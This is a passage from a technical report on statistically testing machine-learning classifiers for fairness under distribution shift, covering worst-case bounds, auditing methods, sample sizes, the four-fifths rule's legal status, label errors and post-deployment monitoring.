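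In the bell-curve example, with two equal groups and a small measured gap $g$, the product is approximately

$$\frac{n\,g^2}{8f},$$

where $f\approx0.4$ is the density of applicants at the boundary. The threshold contains the same factor $1/(8f)$, which cancels. At the 5% level, the test therefore rejects when $g$ exceeds $1.96/\sqrt n$, or 0.062 for 1,000 applicants. An ordinary test of the difference between two proportions uses the same limit.

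The experiments of Si and colleagues are consistent with this. They randomly split each of three datasets 1,000 times, trained one ordinary support vector machine and one designed to be fair, and tested both for equal opportunity. The table also gives the results of Welch's test, a standard comparison of two averages.

| Share of splits in which the test rejected fairness | Arrhythmia | COMPAS | Drug |
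|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, projection test | 68.4% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Ordinary training, Welch's test | 76.1% | 100% | 35.5% |
| Fair training, projection test | 11.6% | 16.6% | 21.6% |
| Fair training, Welch's test | 14.0% | 16.1% | 23.0% |

The projection test is more useful when the definition of fairness consists of several equations. Unlike Welch's test, it can test both parts of equalized odds, or several groups, at once. It also identifies the applicants whose features would have to change to remove the gap.

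Taskesen and colleagues consider only logistic regression, and they compare the groups' average scores among people with positive labels instead of their approval rates. Scores vary smoothly, which makes the theory easier, but using them can change the test's result. On COMPAS, their test stopped rejecting once the penalty on large coefficients was heavy enough. Si and colleagues found that such penalties hardly affected their own test, which kept rejecting. They explain that the penalty shrinks all scores towards 0.5 without necessarily changing any decision. If scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.51 and 0.49, the average scores of two groups can differ by at most 0.02, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 still approves the same people, and approvals are what matter for a decision to deploy.

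### Why a failure to reject proves little

A test whose null hypothesis is fairness limits how often a fair classifier is rejected, but not how often an unfair one is accepted. Suppose two groups' true acceptance rates are 55% and 45%, a gap of 0.1, and a tester runs the ordinary test at the 5% level. The test misses the gap less than 1% of the time with 1,000 cases per group, 48% of the time with 200, and 83% of the time with 50. If the deployer treated a failure to reject as a pass, a developer could improve an unfair classifier's chance of approval by collecting less data.

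Small samples can also make the threshold inaccurate. In a simulation by Taskesen and colleagues, a test that should have rejected a fair classifier 5% of the time did so in 4.05% of runs with 1,000 cases, but in only 0.7% of runs with 100. On average, only 30 of those 100 cases had positive labels and counted towards the criterion. The simulation used a fair classifier, so it doesn't show how often the test would miss an unfair one.

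Si and colleagues add a tolerance by extending their test to the hypothesis that the gap is at most $\epsilon$, but the classifier is still presumed fair unless the data contradict that hypothesis. Taskesen and colleagues advise against using their own test to certify a classifier.

Neither test covers distribution shift. The projection finds the nearest distribution under which the classifier looks fair, but a deployment test must find the distribution under which it looks worst.

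### Presuming the classifier unsafe

A deployment test should start by assuming that the worst-case gap exceeds the tolerance. The tester calculates an upper confidence bound on the gap and approves the classifier only if the bound does not exceed the tolerance. With a 95% bound, an unsafe classifier passes at most 5% of the time, and a classifier tested on too little data is rejected. Shifty follows the same principle when it returns no model.

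For unrestricted reweighting within each group, let $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ be the measured acceptance rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of cases. The bound for shifts that favour group 1 is

$$\frac{1+\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\alpha}-1\;+\;\frac{1.645}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

The factor is 1.645 because only the upper end matters. Adding two standard errors, as in the earlier examples, is slightly stricter. With 200 cases per group, both rates at 0.5 and $\alpha=0.95$, the estimate is 0.053 and the square root is 0.05. The bound is

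$$0.053+\frac{1.645\times0.05}{0.95}\approx0.14,$$

so the classifier fails at a tolerance of 0.1.

This calculation assumes the difference between the sample rates follows a normal distribution. The approximation is good here because each group has 100 approvals and 100 refusals, but it would be poor for a classifier that approved only three people in a group. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size, gives a bound of 0.18 instead.

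More data would help. At $\alpha=0.95$, the worst-case gap stays within 0.1 as long as the ordinary gap is at most 0.045. If the measured gap is zero, the classifier passes in one direction once 1.645 standard errors total at most 0.045, which takes about 670 cases per group. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead, it takes about 1,480.

Even 670 is optimistic, since it relies on a measured gap of exactly zero. A classifier whose true gap is zero will still show a small measured gap in favour of one group or the other, and it has to pass in both directions. With about 2,100 cases per group, it has an 80% chance of passing. The required number depends heavily on the shift size.

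| Smallest subpopulation share $\alpha$ | Worst-case gap if the true gap is zero | Cases per group to pass if the measured gap is zero | Cases per group for an 80% chance of passing in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 135 | 430 |
| 0.97 | 0.031 | 300 | 950 |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 670 | 2,100 |
| 0.93 | 0.075 | 2,560 | 8,100 |

At $\alpha=0.9$ the worst-case gap is 0.11, so no amount of data would be enough to pass. The lender also needs more applicants when the groups differ in size. At $\alpha=0.95$, passing with a measured gap of zero takes about 1,340 applicants in total if the groups are equal, and about 3,700 if group 2 supplies only one applicant in ten.

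The same rule works with the other shift sets if the tester can put a valid upper bound on the worst-case gap. For the Wasserstein audit, the tester needs to use the sample proportions or the split-sample method described earlier, because the audit's published finite-sample theorems don't provide a usable bound.

### An audit that certifies and flags

In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) separate two tasks. Certification checks whether a classifier treats a set of groups equally, and flagging identifies groups it treats differently. Their method needs only the classifier's outputs, the true labels and group membership.

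They measure each group's disparity as the difference between its average on some metric, such as its acceptance rate, and a reference value. To decide whether a disparity of $\epsilon$ is plausible, the method gives each case a weight $w_i$ and looks for the most even weights under which the disparity would be $\epsilon$. It then calculates

$$\ell(\epsilon)=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(n\,w_i),$$

which is zero for equal weights and increases as they become more uneven. For one group, the 95% confidence interval contains every $\epsilon$ for which $\ell(\epsilon)$ is at most 3.84.

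The method reweights the evaluation data, but it accounts for sampling error, not distribution shift. The limit of 3.84 stays the same as the sample grows, but $\ell$ sums over more cases, so the weights must be closer to equal. In the lending example, the interval for the gap extends about 0.1 on either side of zero with 200 cases per group, and 0.01 with 20,000. Tang and colleagues also assume the evaluation cases are independent draws from the population the audit describes.

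Simulations with 2,000 runs each compared the method with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. They also tested a faster version of the method that measures the unevenness of the weights by squared differences. The simulations used the squared errors of a numerical prediction, not approvals and refusals.

| Share of runs in which the 95% region contained the true disparities | Bootstrap | Empirical likelihood | Faster version |
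|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 2,000 cases | 90.0% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| 10 groups, 2,000 cases | 93.3% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| 10 groups, 8,000 cases | 92.8% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

With ten groups and 4,000 cases, the simulation took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with empirical likelihood and about two seconds with the faster version. The faster version is useful for an auditor with many groups, but it needs a larger sample to be reliable.

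Tang and colleagues presume that a classifier is fair and certify it unless the data make zero disparity implausible, so a small sample makes a certificate easier to get. With 200 applicants per group, a classifier with acceptance rates of 54.5% and 45.5% would still qualify. The flagging test starts from the assumption that each group's disparity is at most $\epsilon_0$ and requires evidence that it is larger. This is the right default for calling a classifier unfair, but an unflagged group may be too small for the test to detect a problem.

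The paper's supplement contains the test that a deployer needs. The test assumes a disparity of at least $\epsilon_0$ and rejects that assumption only if the data show a smaller disparity. In large samples, the chance of a false rejection is at most 5% if the threshold for $\ell$ is 2.71, the square of 1.645. Tang and colleagues offer the test as another way to flag groups, but a lender could use it to approve a classifier by setting $\epsilon_0$ to 0.045, the largest ordinary gap allowed at $\alpha=0.95$, and running the test once in each direction.

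The lender would have to correct how the method handles the reference value. On COMPAS, Tang and colleagues compared predictive values, the share of people labelled high-risk who did reoffend. The value was higher for African-American than for white defendants, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.018 to 0.058. This interval is too narrow for 2,174 people and predictive values around 0.6. Its margin of 0.02 on either side is about right for a single rate measured on that many people, but a difference between two groups contains the sampling error of both. Even if the groups were equally large, the margin would be about 0.04 and the interval would include zero.

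The cause seems to be a theorem that lets the auditor estimate the reference value from the same data and then treat it as known. The error in this estimate shrinks no faster than the error in the group's own rate, so the auditor can't ignore it. The coverage simulations couldn't reveal the problem because they used a fixed reference value of zero. In the lending example, treating group 2's acceptance rate as exact would lower the upper bound from 0.14 to 0.11.

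### Several groups, criteria and directions

A real audit rarely makes only one comparison. Four groups form six pairs, and equalized odds compares two rates in two directions for each pair, so the audit needs 24 bounds.

If fairness is the null hypothesis, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of rejecting at least one comparison when all ten are fair. Si and colleagues avoid this with a single joint test. To decide which groups to flag, Tang and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05\,k/m$, where $k$ is its position in the list, and flags every group up to that point. On average, at most 5% of the flagged groups should then be false alarms. They prove this only for groups that don't overlap, but their COMPAS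 analysis includes both "African-American men" and "African-American men under 25", which do.

When the test presumes the classifier is unsafe and passes it only if all 24 bounds are within the tolerance, the tester does not need to correct for multiple comparisons. An unsafe classifier exceeds the tolerance in at least one comparison, and the bound for that comparison falls within the tolerance at most 5% of the time. The largest of the 24 bounds is therefore a valid 95% bound on the largest of the 24 worst-case gaps. The tester can also require a minimum accuracy, tested the same way, without a correction.

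Requiring a classifier to pass every comparison makes safe classifiers fail more often. If a classifier has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent comparisons, it has an 11% chance of passing all of them. Small groups cause most of these failures. For equal opportunity, the 200 lending applicants in each group include only 100 repayers, and the upper bound on the gap is 0.15. The tester should report whether a classifier failed because its gap is clearly too large, which calls for a different classifier, or because the data were inconclusive, which calls for more cases.

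This argument no longer holds if a classifier has to pass only one of several tests. A developer who calculates the bound for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and submits whichever passes, has three chances to get an unsafe classifier approved. Trying several feature scales for the Wasserstein distance also adds chances. Taskesen and colleagues say that tuning the distance to get a favourable result should be prohibited. The deployer can enforce this by fixing the criterion, the shift set and the tolerance before anyone sees the evaluation data.

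### Testing again after a failure

A developer whose classifier fails the test will usually change it and try again. If an unsafe classifier has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes. Collecting new evaluation data each time doesn't solve this, because an unsafe classifier still has a 5% chance of passing on every attempt.

Reusing the same evaluation data adds a second problem. A developer who learns which applicants produced the gap can adjust the classifier to treat those applicants differently. This shrinks the measured gap even if it doesn't reduce the gap in the population, because the evaluation data have in effect become training data.

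A tester can limit both problems by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and dividing the 5% among them. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, and the factor in the bound rises from 1.645 to 2.58. In the lending example, passing in one direction with a measured gap of zero then requires about 1,640 cases per group instead of 670.

Dividing the error rate by the number of attempts works on a single dataset if the developer never sees the data and learns only whether each attempt passed. Every attempt before the last has the same result, "fail", so the developer can't use the results to fit the next classifier to the quirks of the sample. If the tester also reports the size of the gap or the group that caused it, the developer can tailor the next attempt to the data, and the correction is no longer enough. The developer may need that information to repair the classifier, so the tester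 could supply it from a separate dataset and keep the evaluation data for the pass or fail decision.

Adding cases after an inconclusive result also counts as another attempt. A tester who expects to do this should plan the sample sizes in advance and reserve part of the 5% for each attempt.

### Where a tolerance can come from

One way to choose the tolerance, which statistics can't determine, is to convert the gap into a number of people. If 10,000 members of group 2 apply each year, a gap of 0.1 to their disadvantage means 1,000 fewer approvals than they would get at group 1's rate. The lender or its regulator can then decide whether that is acceptable.

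Another source is the process that the classifier would replace. If the loan officers' decisions have a gap of 0.08, the lender may require the classifier to do no worse. The lender should apply the same shift to both. Unrestricted reweighting at $\alpha=0.95$ raises the officers' gap to 0.14, so comparing the classifier's worst case with the officers' ordinary gap would hold the classifier to a stricter standard.

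The best-known threshold is the 80% in the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment practice. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline is a rule of thumb for starting an inquiry and does not determine whether a procedure is lawful. An employer can defend a procedure that falls below the threshold as job-related, and a smaller difference in rates can still count as adverse impact.

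The four-fifths guideline limits a ratio, so the gap it allows depends on the acceptance rates. If the highest rate is 50%, the lowest can be 40%, a gap of 0.1. The allowed gap is 0.18 when the highest rate is 90% and 0.02 when it is 10%. A tester can apply the guideline directly to the worst case. For the lending classifier at $\alpha=0.95$, the lowest rate is 47.4% and the highest is 52.6%, a ratio of 0.9. But with 200 cases per group, the lower 95% confidence limit for this ratio is about 0.74, below the required 0.8, so the classifier fails by this standard too.

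The guideline's legal standing is now in doubt. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. In a June 9, 2026 opinion, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that these guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the federal law against employment discrimination. Such opinions guide the executive branch but don't bind the courts. Mondaq noted after the opinion that the guidelines were still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

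Federal agencies have since begun to withdraw the decades-old hiring guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis. National Law Review reported that the agenda of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts. The rule would take effect in January 2027 and would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. An employer that wants to cite the four-fifths guideline should therefore check whether the final rule has appeared.

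Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would not by itself make large gaps lawful. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would remain liable for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. A deployer may still choose 80% as a tolerance but needs its own reasons for the number, especially in lending, which the guidelines never covered.

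## What a passed test does not guarantee

Even if the lending classifier passes and the lender can defend the amount of data, the shift size and the tolerance, the certificate covers only the target distributions in the shift set and only the classifier the tester examined. It also depends on the evaluation data being a correct record of who applied and what happened to them.

### Cases that the evaluation data lack

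To return to the example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, suppose a hospital tested a sepsis model on emergency patients and now wants to use it in intensive care. Many intensive-care patients are on ventilators, but the emergency records may include no ventilated patients. Reweighting only changes the weight of existing records, so it cannot add such patients to the test.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) describes the problem formally. The source distribution determines the chance of sepsis only for kinds of patients that occur in it. The emergency data include no ventilated patients, so a 5% chance of sepsis in that group fits the data as well as a 95% chance. Chen and Xia propose pairing each new kind of case with similar old ones and measuring how much their outcomes differ. This requires labelled cases from the target, which a tester doesn't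 have before deployment. Their error bound also assumes that predictions change gradually with the features, which is not true of yes-or-no decisions.

A Wasserstein set contains new kinds of patients, because the tester can change emergency patients' feature values to ones that nobody had before. Each patient keeps the old label, so a septic emergency patient who is given a ventilated patient's readings is still labeled septic. In intensive care, however, a fast heartbeat and low blood pressure may follow surgery instead of infection. To represent those patients, the tester has to give the same readings to emergency patients without sepsis, and if that exceeds the budget, the shift set leaves those cases out. Query access doesn't solve the problem, because a tester who submits an invented record of a ventilated patient can see the model's prediction but not whether it is right.

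One simple bound needs no assumption about the newcomers. If they make up a share $s$ of each group and the other patients are distributed as before, then

$$\Delta_{DP}(Q)\le s+(1-s)\,\Delta_{DP}(P),$$

because the model could flag every newcomer in one group and none in the other. With a source gap of 0.02 and one newcomer in ten patients, the bound is 0.118. A hospital with a tolerance of 0.1 would need some evidence about the newcomers before it could approve the model.

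### Changes in how features relate to outcomes

A target population can also contain only kinds of people seen in the source data, but with different outcomes. To study how common this is, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used census and traffic data to train models on one US state, city or year and test them on another. They examined 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. By comparing kinds of cases that occurred in both source and target, they separated the part of each fall due to a different mix of features from the part due to different outcomes among people with the same features. Different outcomes explained more than half of the fall in 87.2% of the pairs. The paper's introduction says 80% of pairs were "primarily" explained this way, but doesn't define "primarily".

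| Move | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Share due to changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause many of these changes in outcomes. When they added people's ability to speak English to the income data, the fall in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Recording another feature can therefore sometimes turn a change in outcomes into a change in the mix of features. The percentages apply only to large falls in accuracy, so they don't show how common changes in outcomes are among all shifts.

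Later studies support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, also moved an insurance model from Nebraska to Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7%, and both kinds of change harmed some subgroups. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compares two models on nine datasets. Both were less accurate on datasets where outcomes had changed than on those where features had changed, although the datasets may also differ in difficulty. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies eight tasks based on business records, four as mainly involving changes in features and four as involving both kinds of change. Its figures describe features, labels and accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of a change in the relation between features and outcomes.

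Common fairness datasets may make this problem look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group in datasets such as Adult and COMPAS and applied it to the smallest. It did almost as well as a model trained for the smaller group, which suggests that features predict outcomes similarly in both. Researchers who create shifts by resampling these datasets will therefore rarely test a classifier against a change in how features predict outcomes.

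In the earlier recession example, changed outcomes alone raised the equalized odds gap from zero to 0.17. A test covers that recession only if the shift set includes it.

| Shift set | Does the equalized odds bound cover the recession? |
|---|---|
| Reweighting within each group and label | Only if $\alpha$ is about 0.54 or less |
| Reweighting by chosen features | No, because outcomes stay fixed for people with the same features |
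| Hellinger distance, with cell contents free to change | Only if group 2 may move by at least 0.18 |
| Hellinger distance, with cell contents fixed | No |
| Wasserstein distance, with fixed labels | Only if the budget lets enough of group 2's defaulters take on repayers' features |
| Intervals for base rates | No, because Asiaee and Aryan assume that repayers and defaulters each look the same as before |
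| Parametric shifts | Only if the tester includes a parameter for how outcomes depend on features |

The first limit follows from group 2's false positive rate, which rises from 0.2 to 0.37. The approved defaulters then have 1.86 times their old weight, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1/1.86 \approx 0.54$. At that setting, the lending classifier's worst-case equalized odds gap is 0.37, so it would fail at any ordinary tolerance. At $\alpha=0.91$ it passes with a tolerance of 0.1, but the recession would still push the gap to 0.17.

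The Worst-Case Sampler tests accuracy more directly. The tester can make the label the mutable variable and hold all features fixed, so only the outcomes of similar people change. The tester still has to decide how much those outcomes may change, and can't determine this from the source data.

### Errors in labels and group membership

Barrainkua and colleagues point out that criteria such as equal opportunity assume unbiased labels. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what happens when that assumption fails. The COMPAS data record whether police arrested a defendant again, not whether the defendant committed another offence. For drug crimes, the gap between arrests and offences can differ greatly by race. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, but police arrest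 black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often.

Fogliato and colleagues assumed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would make reoffending equally common among black and white defendants. They varied how many of these hidden reoffenders COMPAS had rated as high risk. In most cases, the differences between the groups' error rates were larger than in the recorded data.

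The same calculation works for the lending classifier. Suppose 25 of group 2's 500 applicants are labeled as defaulters but would have repaid. If the classifier refused all 25, the group's true positive rate is 200/275, or 0.73, instead of 0.8. If it approved all 25, the false positive rate is 25/225, or 0.11, instead of 0.2. The measured equalized odds gap is zero, but the real gap could be as large as 0.09 before any shift occurs. A tester who can put an upper bound on the share of wrong labels can use the resulting intervals in the worst-case calculation. Demographic parity doesn't need this correction because it ignores the labels.

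Inconsistently recorded features can also look like a change in the population. Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly disadvantaged patients, and its accuracy fell by 6.1%. Their method identified the number of earlier emergency visits as a cause, and they found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, changes in the mix of features no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any sizeable subgroup. A worst-case test on the first hospital's data could not have revealed the mismatch.

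Random errors in recorded group membership tend to hide unfairness. If a share $m$ of each of two equally large groups is recorded in the other group, independently of the classifier's decisions, the measured demographic parity gap is $(1-2m)$ times the real one. If 10% of people are recorded in the wrong group, a real gap of 0.125 is measured as 0.1. Missing entries leave a group's acceptance rate uncertain. If a fifth of group 2 declines to state its group and the classifier approves half of the rest, the group's real acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

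Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found that hiding group labels changed an audit's preferred method for reducing unfairness in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. But Tomar hid the labels only from the training and correction methods and kept them for evaluation, so the result doesn't show that a fairness test can work without them. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists missing group membership as a problem for future research.

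The target may also contain a group that nobody recorded in the source, such as speakers of a minority language. The tester then can't calculate that group's acceptance rate, let alone its worst case. A tester who checks recorded attributes one at a time can also miss groups defined by a combination of them. When a method in Tomar's study narrowed the gap by race or by sex, combinations of race and sex fared worse on some measure in 69.9% of cases. Much of this was noise, because ordinary training runs that differed only in their random seed produced the same pattern in 55% of cases.

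The accuracy check bounds the average loss in every subpopulation above a certain size. This includes groups that the data doesn't record, provided they differ from other people only in the attributes that may shift. The check doesn't bound the fairness gap between those groups and everyone else.

### When the classifier changes its own population

A classifier in use can influence who applies and how. Brokers who serve mostly group 1 might work out which entries on the form make the lending classifier more likely to approve an applicant. If a fifth of the group's 250 refused applicants then change their forms enough to get approval, the classifier accepts 50 more people, of whom 10 would repay and 40 would default. The group's acceptance rate rises to 0.6 and its false positive rate to 0.36, which produces a demographic parity gap of 0.1 and an equalized odds gap of 0.16.

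Applicants may change their entries in response to the classifier. A Wasserstein set with a large enough budget covers this shift, but the lender can't learn the right budget from past changes because earlier applicants had no reason to adapt to a classifier that didn't exist yet. The size of the shift also depends on the classifier, because applicants can change some entries more easily than others. A lender that compares two classifiers at the same shift size may therefore favor the one that is easier to manipulate.

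Decisions can also change outcomes. Barrainkua and colleagues mention that medication may change how an illness progresses. If a model's warnings lead doctors to treat patients early, fewer of those patients deteriorate, and correct warnings begin to look like false alarms. In lending, people the bank refuses have less chance to build a repayment record, which may count against them when they apply again.

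Shifts can accumulate. If the population moves by at most $\delta$ each year, it can be $5\delta$ from the source after five years, so a test with a shift size of $\delta$ covers only the first year.

### Updates after the test

If a lender retrains its classifier every quarter, its certificate soon applies to a model it no longer uses. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study when an auditor can identify updates that preserve the audited demographic parity gap. The owner supplies cases with the current model's decisions and names a class of models that the next one will come from. The auditor doesn't need to know how the current model works. In weak auditing, the auditor must find one model in the class whose gap matches the current gap as closely as the class allows, within a margin $\epsilon$. In strong auditing, the auditor must find all such models.

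Their main theorem uses what they call the SP dimension, named after statistical parity, another term for demographic parity. It measures how many patterns of approval and refusal the class can produce on a sample, counting patterns as one if they do not differ in how they treat the two groups. For example, classifiers that draw a straight line through data on sex and age can produce all eight patterns for three suitably placed people, but only five of these differ in how they treat the two sexes.

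By the theorem, weak auditing is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite, and the number of cases needed grows at least in proportion to the dimension divided by $\epsilon^2$. The researchers also conclude that neither kind of auditing is possible for a class with infinite VC dimension, a standard measure that counts every pattern separately. An owner who reserves the right to switch to any model therefore can't get approval in advance.

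For a class of $N$ models and a failure probability $\beta$, they give a sufficient sample size of about

$$\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{8N}{\beta}.$$

With 1,000 models, a margin of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%, the test requires about 86,000 cases. Testing a single finished update requires far fewer, so a lender that already has its new classifier should repeat the test.

Even a successful audit of this kind doesn't guarantee that a worst-case certificate still holds, because the theorem concerns the gap on the population the auditor sampled. In the regional example, the lending classifier approves 60% of city applicants and 40% of rural ones in each group. If an update changes these rates to 80% and 20%, the ordinary demographic parity gap is still zero, but the worst-case gap at $\alpha=0.8$ rises from 0.05 to 0.15 when only the regional mix can shift.

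The update could also reverse which group is worse off. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) notes that Ajarra and Basu use an absolute difference, which drops the direction of the disparity. If the update changed a 0.08 advantage for group 1 into a 0.08 advantage for group 2, the gap would count as preserved.

### The cost of rejecting a classifier

A worst-case test can also reject a useful classifier because of a population that never appears. Jin and colleagues found that real shifts can be milder than the worst case. If the classifier is rejected, somebody still has to decide on the loans. Suppose the loan officers' decisions have a gap of 0.08 every year, while the classifier's gap is zero in ordinary years and 0.12 in bad years. The classifier fails at a tolerance of 0.1, but its average gap is smaller than the officers' if fewer than two thirds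 of the years are bad.

Subbaswamy and colleagues made a similar comparison for accuracy. They selected the emergency patients for whom their sepsis model did worst and applied qSOFA, a simple score that clinicians already used, to the same patients. The model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every subpopulation size, even though selecting patients this way favored qSOFA. Rejecting the model for its worst-case accuracy alone would have left doctors with a less accurate tool for those patients.

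The best reply to this objection is to use the test as a screen, where a failure can lead to conditions of use instead of rejection. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest including a badly served subpopulation in a "warning label". For the lending classifier, the lender could use a label to warn branches that the demographic parity gap reaches 0.05 when the city's share of applicants differs between the groups by 25 percentage points. A branch can check this difference from applications alone, before anyone repays or defaults. The label still depends on the assumption that approval rates within each region stay the same, so the lender also has to monitor the classifier after deployment.

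The lender can check for gaps in acceptance rates as soon as it makes its decisions. Equalized odds is harder to monitor because outcomes take months or years to arrive, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can still track the default rate among approved applicants, which in the recession example rises from 20% to 52% in group 2. To estimate true and false positive rates, it could approve a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and accept the extra losses. Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled sample from the target distribution can help a great deal.

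Monitors that work without labels give faster warnings. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a type of pretrained model that classifies tabular data. The method briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a set of familiar, labelled cases. If the new batch resembles the familiar cases, changing those predictions makes the model worse on the familiar ones. If the batch is very different, the model can do both, and the monitor raises an alarm.

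On 14 datasets, the method detected harmful shifts at least as well as the alternatives and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. But Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method separates shifted batches from familiar ones only for extreme shifts, and the theorem's condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it. A monitor that relies only on features and predictions cannot detect a change that affects only outcomes, such as the recession, because everything it measures stays the same.

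There is little evidence on how well worst-case fairness bounds hold after deployment. The nearest examples are the second-hospital accuracy check by Subbaswamy and colleagues, the census comparison by Chen and colleagues, and the HELOC experiment by Ehyaei and colleagues. None of them calculated a fairness bound before deployment and then compared it with the gap among the people the classifier later classified.
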